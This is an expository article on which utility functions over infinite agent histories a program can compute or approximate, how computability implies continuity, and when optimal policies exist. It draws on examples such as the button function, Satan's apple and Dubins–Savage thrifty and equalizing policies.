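# Computability and continuity constraints on utility over infinite histories

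## Infinite histories and what a program can read of them

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. If the agent keeps acting with no fixed end, the outcome is an infinite sequence of everything it does and observes, and nobody ever has the whole sequence. Researchers in decision theory and theoretical computer science have therefore studied which utility functions over infinite sequences a program can evaluate, and which of them allow a best way of acting. For some simple goals, a program can't evaluate the utility function, no best way of acting exists, or both.

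The usual example is the button function. An agent may press a button on any day, and utility is 1 if it ever does and 0 if it never does. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) used 10 for a press and −10 for none, and a reviewer of the essay restated the example with 1 and 0. The agent's history can be recorded as a sequence, with 1 for a day with a press and 0 for a day without one. If the record begins 0000001, an observer knows on the seventh day that utility is 1, whatever happens later. After a million zeros, the observer still can't tell what the utility is, because a press tomorrow would make it 1 and an unbroken run of zeros would make it 0. No finite number of days can establish that the record is all zeros. Demski notes that having the agent's source code may not help either, because there is no general way to tell from a program's code whether it will eventually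 do a given thing.

### Histories, policies and expected utility

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver. A history is the resulting infinite sequence of actions and percepts. A prefix is a finite beginning of a history, which is all that anyone has observed at any given time. (*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead uses "history" for the finite record.) Actions and percepts each come from a finite set. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are four possible steps, so there are 16 prefixes of length two and about a million of length ten. There are as many complete histories as real numbers.

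A policy is a rule that gives an action for every prefix, such as "wait until the lamp lights, then press". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept for every prefix and next action. Percepts may depend on the agent's earlier actions but not on its later ones. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every prefix, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These prefix probabilities then determine the probability of every measurable set of histories. The expected utility of a policy in an environment is the average utility of the histories they can produce, weighted by probability.

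Suppose the lamp is broken with probability 1/3, in which case it stays dark forever. A working lamp lights each day with probability 1/2. The policy above presses the button on the first day the lamp is lit. A working lamp eventually lights with probability 1, so the expected value of the button function is 2/3. A working lamp could stay dark forever, and that history has utility 0, but it has probability 0 and so does not affect the expected value.

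An optimal policy has the highest expected utility of any policy. Such a policy may not exist, because the expected utilities of the available policies can approach a number that none of them reaches. Much of the theory therefore uses epsilon-optimal policies, whose expected utility is within epsilon of the supremum, the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. If the supremum is 1 and epsilon is 0.01, any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.99 is epsilon-optimal.

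Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has a standard utility function. Each percept contains a number, the reward, and the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks over time. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factors with a finite total, so the sum is always finite. The button function is not of this type, because a press on day one million counts as much as a press today.

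### How a program handles an endless input

The standard model is the Type-2 machine, which Tavana and Weihrauch (2011), in *Turing machines on represented sets, a model of computation for Analysis*, describe as a Turing machine with input tapes, work tapes and a one-way output tape. An input tape can hold an infinite sequence, and there is no fixed limit on how far along it the machine can read. To output a finite word, the machine must halt with that word on the output tape, having read only finitely many symbols. To output an infinite sequence, it runs forever, writing one symbol at a time, and cannot change a symbol once it is written. In both cases, according to *Complete Multi-Representations of Sets in a Computable Measure Space* (2010), each finite piece of output depends only on a finite piece of input.

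The program has no preset limit on how much it reads. It may stop after three symbols on one history and after three billion on another.

A utility function is computable if some program, reading the history as needed, prints its value to any requested precision and halts. The idea goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel. Around 1912, more than two decades before Turing machines, he called a number computable if one can obtain a fraction within 1/n of it for any n, and he extended the idea to functions. Avigad and Brattka (2012) tell this history in *Computability and analysis* and explain why the definition is stated in terms of precision rather than digits. Suppose a program's successive approximations to a number have all been 1/2 so far. The next could be just above or just below 1/2, and the first binary digit depends on which, so the program may never be able to print that digit,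 even though it can print the number to within a thousandth.

For example, let utility be 2^−n if the first press comes on day n, and 0 if no press ever comes. A program that has to get within 0.001 reads nine days. If it finds a press, it prints the exact value. Otherwise the true value is at most 2^−10, which is less than 0.001, so it prints 0 and halts. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines computability using such bounds. A program calculates a lower and an upper bound on the utility of the whole history from each prefix, and the two bounds must converge to the true value as the prefix grows. In the example, until a press comes, the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound halves every day.

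Weaker notions of computability drop the guarantee about error. For example, a function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. The button function is lower semicomputable because a program can start with an estimate of 0, keep reading the history, and change the estimate to 1 if it reaches a press. The estimates converge to the right value on every history, but if there is no press, the program can never confirm that 0 is correct.

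A construction that the logician Ernst Specker published in 1949 shows how large the unknown error can be. In one modern version, we number all computer programs, run them side by side, and add 2^−k to a running total when program k halts. The total rises but never exceeds a fixed bound, so it converges. But a program that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow, and no algorithm can determine how much the total will still grow. Avigad and Brattka explain that the limit is not a computable number, although a simple procedure approaches it from below.

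An upper semicomputable function is one that a program can approximate from above, again with no bound on the remaining error. An example is the opposite of the button function, which gives utility 1 if the agent never presses the button and 0 if it does. The program starts with an estimate of 1 and lowers it to 0 at the first press. If a function is both lower and upper semicomputable, a program can run both approximations and halt once the gap between them is small enough, so the function is computable.

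Limit computable functions are a wider class. A program's guesses for such a function converge to the right value, but they may move both up and down along the way. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer will be nearly right if the program runs long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is. An example is a utility of 1 for exactly one press and 0 otherwise. The guess starts at 0, rises to 1 at the first press, and drops back to 0 for good if there is a second. For a goal such as "press infinitely often", no ordinary program's guesses settle on the right answer for every history, so the utility is not even limit computable.

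### Distance between histories, and continuity

Whether a program can evaluate a function depends heavily on whether the function jumps, and defining a jump requires a notion of distance. The distance between two different histories is 2 to the minus the length of their common prefix. Histories that first differ after ten steps are 1/1024 apart, however much they differ afterwards, and histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1. A sequence of histories converges to a limit if the distance to the limit shrinks to zero. This means that for any length, all the histories from some point in the sequence onwards agree with the limit up to that length. Mathematicians call the set of histories with this distance a Cantor space.

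In the history "pressed on day n", the agent presses on day n only. This history has the same percepts as "never pressed" and agrees with it for the first n − 1 days. The two become arbitrarily close as n grows, so the sequence "pressed on day 1", "pressed on day 2", and so on converges to "never pressed", even though every history in the sequence contains a press.

A utility function is continuous if, for every history and every tolerance, some prefix of the history fixes the utility to within that tolerance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, express the same condition using the highest and lowest utility among all histories that begin with a given prefix. If the function is continuous, both values converge to the utility of the actual history as the prefix gets longer. For the button function, they converge on any history that contains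 a press, since both equal 1 from that day on. On a history without a press, the highest remains 1 and the lowest remains 0 forever. The button function is therefore discontinuous at exactly the histories in which the agent never presses the button.

A function is continuous if it is both upper and lower semicontinuous, and some results need only one of these properties. A function is upper semicontinuous if, whenever histories converge, the utility of the limit is at least the limit superior of their utilities, which is the highest level to which those utilities keep returning, exactly or ever more nearly. Utility can then jump up at the limit but not down. A function is lower semicontinuous if the utility of the limit is at most the limit inferior, the lowest such level, so utility can jump down but not up. The button function is 1 for every history in the sequence "pressed on day n" and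 0 at the limit. Because it jumps down, it is lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous.

The four examples line up as follows.

| Utility of a history | What a program can do | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−n if the first press is on day n, 0 if there is none | Compute it | Continuous |
| 1 if there is ever a press, otherwise 0 (the button function) | Approximate it from below | Lower semicontinuous only |
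| 1 if there is never a press, otherwise 0 | Approximate it from above | Upper semicontinuous only |
| 1 if there is exactly one press, otherwise 0 | Approximate it in the limit | Neither |

The second and third columns match because each computability condition implies the corresponding continuity condition. Borel remarked that a computable function of a real number must be continuous, and the corresponding fact for infinite sequences is a basic theorem about Type-2 machines. For approximation from below, Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, define lower semicomputability as the constructive version of lower semicontinuity. They require that for any threshold r, a program can list prefixes that together cover exactly the histories with utility above r. For the button function with r = 1/2, these are the prefixes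 that end in a press. The converse does not hold, since a constant function whose value is Specker's limit is continuous but uncomputable.

### The other continuity, in von Neumann and Morgenstern

In decision theory, "continuity" is one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires that there be a probability p at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam might be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

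This axiom varies a probability and keeps the outcomes fixed. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021) finds no single standard meaning of "continuous" in economics. It distinguishes conditions that rely on closeness between the options themselves from conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, which rely only on closeness between numbers from 0 to 1. The axiom therefore does not require similar outcomes to be valued similarly.

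An agent that maximises the expected value of the button function satisfies the axiom, even though the function is discontinuous over histories. If a lottery gives a press with probability p and no press ever with probability 1 − p, its expected utility is p, which rises continuously from 0 to 1.

The reverse can happen too. As *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (2024) notes, axioms of this type serve to exclude lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration takes absolute priority over another. Suppose an agent wants above all a press on day 1 and, only as a tie-breaker, a lit lamp on day 2. Let A be a press and a lit lamp, B a press and a dark lamp, and C no press. A lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worse than B whenever p is below 1, because it risks losing the press, and better than B when p = 1. No value of p makes the agent indifferent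 between the lottery and B, so the axiom fails. Yet the agent's ranking of any two histories depends only on the first two days, so nothing in the remote future can make it jump. From here on, "continuous" refers to continuity over histories.

### The universal prior

An agent rarely knows which environment it is in, so calculating a policy's expected utility requires assigning probabilities to the possible environments. The universal prior, which descends from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the most inclusive assignment in common use. It gives every computable environment a positive weight, with more for shorter programs. By the usual convention, which Wyeth and Hutter follow, the weight of an environment is 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Ten extra bits therefore cut the weight by a factor of 1024. The prior's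 probability for a given series of percepts is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual environments give it. An environment in which the lamp first lights on day one million has a short description, so its weight is not negligible, and the dark days before then do not refute it. In pure prediction, forecasts from this mixture converge quickly to the correct ones if the data come from any computable source. However, the mixture is not itself computable. Leike and Hutter, who study it as the belief system of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward, class it as lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach its probabilities from below by adding more environments to the sum, but without a bound on how much is still missing.

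## Why a computable utility function must be continuous

A program that evaluates a history must eventually stop, having read only a finite beginning. The rest of the history could be different without changing the program's answer. So a computable utility function can't depend much on the remote future, which is what continuity requires. Borel made a similar remark about functions of real numbers.

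### The proof

Suppose a program computes a utility function u. Given a history h and a tolerance of 0.01, we run the program on h to approximate u(h) to within half the tolerance, 0.005. Because u is computable, the program halts and prints a number q. It halts after finitely many steps, so it has read only finitely many symbols of h. Let n be the furthest position it has read.

If the program reads another history h′ that begins with the same n symbols, it goes through the same steps and prints q again. Its output is always within 0.005 of the true utility, so u(h) and u(h′) differ by at most 0.01. The same argument works for any history and any positive tolerance, so u is continuous.

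Suppose a program computes the button function to within 1/4. The record with no presses has utility 0, so the program must print a number no higher than 1/4 for it. Suppose it does this after reading 5,000 days. It will print the same number for a record with 5,000 zeros and a press on day 5,001, but the utility of that record is 1, so the answer is off by at least 3/4. A program that keeps reading until it sees a press avoids this mistake, but it never gives an answer for the record with no presses. The same argument rules out any precision finer than 1/2. At exactly 1/2, a program can print 1/2 without reading anything and be within 1/2 of the utility of every history.

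A jump at a single history is enough to make a utility function uncomputable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives an example that assigns 1 to every infinite sequence of a's and b's except abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep growing by one. That sequence gets 0, but no finite beginning can confirm that the pattern will continue. The jump is harmless in this example because no random process with finitely many states produces that exact sequence with positive probability, so the expected utility is always 1. The button function, applied to a record of zeros and ones, also jumps at only one history, but an agent can produce that history with certainty by never pressing the button.

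A computable utility function must be continuous even if the machine computing it has an oracle, an outside source that correctly answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. In a finite run, the machine can ask the oracle only finitely many questions, and the answers don't depend on the unread part of the history, so the same proof applies. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* concludes more generally that no oracle lets a Type-2 machine compute a discontinuous function.

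A program could instead receive the source code that generates the history. For functions of real numbers, Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved that a program given the code for its input can still compute only functions that are continuous on the computable inputs. Ceitin independently proved a slightly different version. Avigad and Brattka, who describe the theorem, call it deep, whereas they consider Borel's observation obvious. A short argument shows that the button function can't be computed even from source code. For any program, we can write code for an agent that presses the button only on the day that program halts, if it ever does. Evaluating the agent's utility to within 1/4 would reveal whether the program halts, and Turing proved that no single procedure can determine this for all programs.

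### Counting utility functions

A program is a finite text, so we can list all programs, shortest first. This means there are at most as many computable utility functions as whole numbers. Constant functions alone are far more numerous, since there is one for every real number and Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers.

There are exactly as many continuous functions as real numbers. Every history is a limit of histories that eventually repeat one fixed symbol forever, and we can list those histories. The values of a continuous function on this list determine all its other values.

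There are even more utility functions in total. Suppose we could pair histories with yes/no utility functions so that every such function was paired with some history. Let u_h be the function paired with h, and define v(h) = 1 − u_h(h). Then v differs from each u_h at h, so v is not paired with any history, which contradicts the assumption. Almost all utility functions are therefore discontinuous, and almost all continuous ones are uncomputable.

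The counting argument doesn't tell us much about the goals anyone might have, because any goal a person can write down is a finite text, and there are no more of these than there are programs. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* asks whether computability excludes any preferences we care about representing. The button function is better evidence on that question, because it takes one sentence to state and the theorem excludes it. Its exclusion is part of the essay's case for assigning value to events instead of whole histories.

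### A continuous function that no program computes

We can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define the utility of a record as the sum of 2^−n over every n for which program n halts and the nth symbol is 1. A press on day n adds 2^−n to the utility if program n halts, and nothing if it doesn't. This function is continuous because all the days after day n together add at most 2^−n. For example, the first ten days determine the utility to within 1/1024.

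Suppose a program could compute this utility function. We could then find out whether program 5 halts by asking for the utility, to within 0.01, of the record with a single press on day 5. The true value is 1/32, or about 0.031, if program 5 halts and 0 if it doesn't, so we could tell from the answer. The same method would work for every other program, so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The argument doesn't use the record with a press every day, whose utility is the uncomputable limit of Specker's construction. Even for records with finitely many presses, where the utility is an ordinary fraction, there is no general way to calculate it.

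With an oracle for the halting problem, a program can compute the function to within 2^−n by reading n days and asking the oracle about n programs. Every continuous function is computable with some oracle, as *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) states for functions on infinite binary sequences. So continuity is the only constraint that comes from the input being infinite. Computability also requires that a program can work out the function's values from finite prefixes without an oracle.

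### One horizon for all histories

Continuity allows the prefix needed for a given tolerance to be short for one history and very long for another. But if there are finitely many symbols, each tolerance has a single horizon H that works for all histories, so any two histories that agree on their first H symbols have utilities within the tolerance of each other. Yang and colleagues derive this from the Heine–Cantor theorem, by which a continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous. An argument about prefixes shows that the space of histories is compact.

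A prefix is unsettled if two histories that begin with it have utilities further apart than the tolerance. Suppose no H works. Then there are unsettled prefixes of every length. Only finitely many symbols are possible at each position, so infinitely many of these prefixes share a first symbol. Among those, infinitely many share a second symbol, and so on. Together, these shared symbols form a complete history. Each of its prefixes is the beginning of an unsettled prefix and is therefore unsettled too. But by continuity, some prefix of this history fixes the utility to within half the tolerance, so the utilities of any two histories that begin with it are no further apart than the tolerance. This is a contradiction, so some H works.

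For a computable function, a program can find H. The procedure that Yang and colleagues give tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, running the utility program on every prefix of each length. It stops at the first H for which no run tries to read past the end of its prefix. The search always ends, but it is impractical, since with four possible steps there are about 5 × 10^39 prefixes of length 66. Borel already knew that such a bound was needed. In a footnote that Avigad and Brattka quote, he wrote that computing a function to a given precision requires knowing how its value varies with its input.

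The utility program has to halt on every history, including histories that no program could generate. In 1952 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that there is a computable infinite tree of zeros and ones with no computable infinite path, as Brattka (2016) recounts in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*. Let the utility of a history be the number of symbols before it leaves Kleene's tree. Every history that a program can generate eventually leaves the tree, so a program can calculate its utility, but these utilities have no upper limit and no fixed horizon is enough to determine them all. Ignoring uncomputable histories would be risky, because if a fair coin decides each day whether a lamp lights, the resulting history is uncomputable with probability 1.

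For a discounted sum of rewards, we can calculate the horizon by hand. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If two histories agree for H steps, their later rewards can differ by at most 1 each, so the two utilities differ by at most

0.9^H + 0.9^(H+1) + … = 0.9^H / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9^H.

This bound is about 0.0106 at H = 65 and 0.0096 at H = 66, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires a horizon of 66 steps. A tolerance of 0.001 requires 88. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 requires 917. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) prove continuity even when rewards and discount factors depend on the entire history so far, provided that the rewards are bounded and the factors stay below some fixed number less than 1. Yang and colleagues use the horizon to turn an endless learning problem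 into a finite one. Whether later benefits deserve less weight is a separate ethical question.

With infinitely many possible symbols, the continuity theorem still holds, but there may be no single horizon H that works for every history. Suppose a dial shows some whole number k on day 1, and utility is 1 if the agent presses the button on day k + 1 and 0 otherwise. A program can read the dial, check day k + 1 and halt, so the function is computable and continuous. But for any proposed H, the dial might show a larger number, and utility would then depend on a day after H. The argument about unsettled prefixes fails at its first step, because infinitely many prefixes can be spread over infinitely many first symbols.

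A computable utility function must also be bounded if the set of symbols is finite. Some length H is enough for the first H symbols to determine the utility to within a range of 1, and there are only finitely many prefixes of that length. The St. Petersburg game pays 2^n if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Its payoffs are unbounded although each toss has only two outcomes, so no program can compute them for every sequence of tosses. de Blanc allows percepts to be any natural numbers, so a utility equal to the number an agent reads on a dial is computable but unbounded. He proved that if a computable utility function has no upper bound and the agent's prior resembles the universal prior, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

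### Which goals are continuous

Main and Randour prove that a yes/no goal is continuous only if there is a fixed number of steps after which every history has either met it or failed it for good. This follows from the uniform horizon with a tolerance of 1/2, since utilities of 0 and 1 are further apart than that. For example, "press within a million days" is continuous, but "press at some point" is not. A continuous yes/no goal is also computable, because a program can store whether each of the finitely many prefixes of that length meets the goal. No finite table can store all the values of the sum over halting programs, because there are infinitely many.

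Computer scientists who study endless games and automatic controllers use a few standard types of goal, including three yes/no goals: something happens eventually, always, or infinitely often. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) classifies such goals by whether adding or removing a finite beginning can change the result. An "eventually" goal that is met stays met if we add days at the start, an "always" goal that is met stays met if we remove them, and neither change affects an "infinitely often" goal.

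The long-run average of rewards is another common goal, but it may not converge. If rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) therefore uses the limit inferior of the averages, which is 1/3 here.

| Goal | What a finite beginning can settle | Continuity | What a program can do |
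|---|---|---|---|
| Press eventually | Success, but not failure | Lower semicontinuous only | Approximate it from below |
| Press every day | Failure, but not success | Upper semicontinuous only | Approximate it from above |
| Press infinitely often | Nothing | Neither | Not even approximate it in the limit |
| Long-run average reward | Nothing | Neither | Not even approximate it in the limit |
| Discounted sum of rewards | The utility, to within a shrinking error | Continuous | Compute it, if the rewards and discount factor are computable |

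Some discontinuous goals have continuous substitutes. Yang and colleagues analyse a version of "eventually", proposed by Littman and others in 2017, in which the opportunity expires each day with a fixed probability. The utility of a history is the probability that the press comes before the opportunity expires. If the daily probability is 10%, a history with the first press on day n has utility 0.9^(n−1), and the horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is 44 days. The drawback is that the agent now prefers an early press to a late one, which the original goal did not require.

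Goals that depend only on the remote future can't be softened in this way without becoming a different kind of goal. Suppose that a utility function u is continuous and that changing finitely many symbols of a history never changes its utility. Take any two histories x and y and any tolerance. By continuity, there is an n such that every history sharing the first n symbols of x has utility within the tolerance of u(x). Let z be the history that matches x for the first n symbols and y from then on. Its utility is within the tolerance of u(x), but it is also exactly u(y), since z differs from y in at most n places. So u(x) and u(y) differ by no more than the tolerance. This holds for every tolerance, so they are equal. The utility function is therefore constant, and an agent that has it is indifferent between all histories.

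*Continuous Positional Payoffs* (Kozachinskiy, 2020) uses continuity to distinguish discounted sums from other classical payoffs, such as the long-run average, that do not depend on any finite beginning of the history.

Even a program that may revise its guesses forever can't converge to the right utility on every history for a goal of this type, unless the goal is constant. Suppose a program could do this for "press infinitely often". We feed it days with a press until its guess rises above 3/4, which must happen because the utility would be 1 if the presses continued forever. Then we feed it days without a press until its guess falls below 1/4, which must happen because the utility would be 0 if the presses never resumed. If we repeat this forever, the resulting history has infinitely many presses, but the guesses keep moving above 3/4 and below 1/4, so they never converge. For any other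 non-constant goal of this type, we can do the same by switching between two histories with different utilities.

These arguments assume that every sequence of symbols is a possible history. In an environment with irreversible steps, a goal about the remote future can be continuous without being constant. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms on the first day and can never leave it, and utility depends only on which room it stays in forever. This goal is continuous because the first day determines the utility. Main and Randour show that, in environments with finitely many states, a goal about the remote future is continuous exactly when any two situations the agent could stay in forever have the same utility whenever it can move from one to the other. For example, if the agent can wait in the hallway for as long as it likes, waiting forever is the limit of entering either room later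 and later. A continuous utility function that depends only on the remote future must then give both rooms the same value.

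## Goals for which no best policy exists

A jump in a utility function can leave an agent with no best policy, even if the agent can easily evaluate the function. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button on day t, and 0 if it never does. A first press is worth 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Pressing a day later is always better, so a policy's expected utility can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. An agent that keeps waiting because the next day is better never presses the button and gets 0.

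The ordinary button function is also discontinuous, but it has a best policy if the button works, because a press on any day gives utility 1. Whether a best policy exists can depend on the environment. Suppose utility is 1 if a lamp ever lights and 0 otherwise, and only the agent's first button press has any effect. If a first press on day t lights the lamp with probability 1 − 1/t, the expected utilities are the same as in Wyeth and Hutter's example, so this yes/no goal has no best policy.

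### Waiting puzzles in philosophy

The philosopher John Pollock published a case of this kind in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. If the wine gains one unit of utility a day, drinking it on day t is worth t, and there is no upper limit. This is worse than the button example, where a press on day 100 is within 0.01 of anything the agent could achieve, because whatever day the agent drinks the wine, it could have gained arbitrarily more by waiting.

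Randomising can make the expected utility infinite, but it doesn't settle when to drink. Suppose the owner drinks on day 2 with probability 1/2, on day 4 with probability 1/4, on day 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the owner is certain to drink the wine eventually. But whichever day comes up, drinking one day later would have been better.

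*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven for one day in Hell. Each time the man comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. If he stops after n deals, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven. If he accepts every deal, he spends eternity in Hell. According to the paper, he makes a plain mistake, since he ignores the deals he will accept later. The paper therefore presents a harder puzzle, Satan's apple, in which the argument for going on doesn't depend on that mistake.

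Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any of them. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Satan argues that she should take piece 1 whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple without being expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

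Suppose piece n is 2^−n of the apple and expulsion is as bad as losing 1,000 apples. Taking the first n pieces is then worth 1 − 2^−n, while taking all of them is worth −999. In this pattern, which philosophers have called a discontinuity at infinity, a sequence of ever better choices converges to a choice worth far less than the limit of their values. In the button example, the choices to press on day 2, day 3 and so on get better and better, but they converge to never pressing, which is worse than all of them.

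Someone could exploit such preferences. Suppose that from day 2 onwards, the agent in the button example pays a fee for each postponement, equal to half the resulting gain. Postponing raises the value of its plan from 0.5 towards 1, so the gains add up to 0.5 and the fees add up to 0.25. Each fee is worth paying if the agent presses the next day. If it always postpones, it ends up with −0.25, although it could have had 0.5 by pressing on day 2.

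### When a best policy must exist

If there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the utility function u is bounded and upper semicontinuous (it never jumps down at a limit), then every environment has a policy that maximises expected utility. In their work on a generalised version of AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists by assuming that u is continuous, but upper semicontinuity is enough.

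To prove this, let V be the supremum of the expected utilities, and choose deterministic policies π₁, π₂, … whose expected utilities converge to V. Deterministic policies are enough because the expected utility of a randomised policy is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic ones.

There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list begin with the same one. After one step there are finitely many prefixes, so infinitely many of those policies also choose the same action after each prefix. Repeating this argument at every step gives a limit policy π made up of the shared choices. For every n, policies arbitrarily far down the list match π for the first n steps. In other words, the space of policies is compact.

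We still need to show that π achieves V. For any history h, let u_n(h) be the supremum of the utilities of all histories that share the first n steps of h. As n grows, u_n(h) never increases, and it converges to u(h). If it stayed above u(h) by a fixed margin, there would be histories converging to h whose utilities also stayed above u(h) by a fixed margin, which upper semicontinuity rules out.

Now take a policy π_k that matches π for the first n steps. Utility never exceeds u_n, and u_n depends only on the first n steps, which have the same probabilities under both policies. Writing E for expected value, we get

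E[u] under π_k ≤ E[u_n] under π_k = E[u_n] under π.

Since k can be as large as we like, V is at most the expected value of u_n under π, for every n. As n grows, this expected value falls to the expected utility of π, because u is bounded. So π has expected utility at least V, and no policy can have more than V.

The last step of the proof fails in the button example because the supremum of the utilities still possible stays at 1 instead of falling to 0, the utility of never pressing.

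The theorem also needs the set of actions to be finite. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If utility keeps rising towards a ceiling as life gets longer, no choice is best, even though utility is continuous because it depends only on the number the person names. The theorem still holds with infinitely many percepts if utility is bounded, because some finite set of percept series always has nearly all of the probability.

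For goals that concern only percepts, upper semicontinuity is also necessary for a best policy to exist in every environment. Suppose the agent has at least two actions, and utility jumps down by d or more at some percept sequence e. Then for each t there is a sequence e_t that matches e for the first t steps and has utility at least u(e) + d. We can construct an environment that produces e unless the agent presses a button. If the agent first presses it on day t, the environment switches to e_t with a probability chosen so that the press raises expected utility by exactly d(1 − 1/t). Pressing one day later is then always better, as in the lamp example.

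A goal with a jump can still have a best policy in a particular environment. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study how to reach a target before entering a failure region, as when an aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision. They prove that a best policy exists under some technical conditions on the actions and the random dynamics, provided that the process always reaches the target or fails in finite time, which rules out waiting forever. In the lamp example, suppose the button has a 10% chance of breaking each night. A first press on day t now succeeds with probability 0.9^(t−1) × (1 − 1/t). This is highest on day 4, at about 0.547, so the agent should press then.

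### Value given up and value never collected

An agent that waits forever seems to make no mistake on any particular day. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage made this precise in their book *How to Gamble If You Must* by splitting optimality into two conditions.

Let the attainable value after a prefix be the supremum of the expected utilities the agent can still achieve from there. At the start it is V. Whatever the agent does, the attainable value can't rise on average, because otherwise V would have been higher to begin with. So as a policy runs, the expected attainable value stays level or falls, and it converges to some limit L. This limit is at least the expected utility of the policy, because a policy can't deliver more than is attainable. The shortfall of any policy is therefore the sum of two losses, neither of which can be negative:

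V − E[u] = (V − L) + (L − E[u]).

A policy is thrifty if V = L, meaning it never gives up attainable value by choosing a worse action. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe such a policy as free of "immediate, irremediable mistakes". A policy is equalizing if L = E[u], meaning it eventually delivers the value it has kept attainable. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010) state in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* that this holds "in great generality".

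For the example with 1 − 1/t, the losses are as follows.

| Policy | Value given up by acting | Value never collected | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on day 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Press on day 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Toss a coin on day 1: heads, press on day 100; tails, never press | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Never press | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Never pressing is the only thrifty policy here, since every press gives up 1/t, but it is also one of the worst policies. Eve is in the same position when she takes every piece. At each step she could still stop later and get almost the whole apple without being expelled, so no single piece reduces what she can still achieve, but taking them all gets her expelled.

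The same failure can occur when a best policy exists. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Saying "1" every time is optimal, but no single answer affects whether he wins, so Fred may reason each time that it doesn't matter and say "0". Always saying "0" is thrifty, since he could still win after any number of zeros, but it isn't equalizing, because he never wins. An agent that checks only whether each action preserves attainable value can't distinguish the two policies. Agents that trust their successors to press the button face a related problem, the procrastination paradox.

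Upper semicontinuity makes every policy equalizing. After n steps of a history h, the attainable value is at most u_n(h), the supremum of the utilities still possible. Since u_n(h) decreases to u(h), the limit L can't exceed the policy's expected utility. A thrifty policy is therefore optimal. With finitely many actions, some action always preserves the attainable value, and choosing such an action at every step gives a best policy.

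When rewards are discounted, the value that can remain uncollected after n steps shrinks to zero as n grows. Some continuous-time problems have the same property. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) studies one where every strategy is equalizing, so any thrifty strategy is optimal.

### Changing the goal

One proposal is to accept only upper semicontinuous utility functions, so that an agent which preserves value at each step can't procrastinate forever. Arntzenius and colleagues regard similar restrictions on decision theory, such as bans on infinitely many options or on unbounded utilities, as ad hoc and would use them only as a last resort.

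The restriction matters because meeting it means changing the goal. In the button example, the utility of never pressing must be at least as high as the limit of the utilities of later and later presses. We could raise the utility of never pressing from 0 to 1, but then never pressing would be the best policy. Or we could leave it at 0 and let the value of a press shrink towards 0 as the days pass. This gives the agent a reason to act, but the original goal valued late presses more than early ones.

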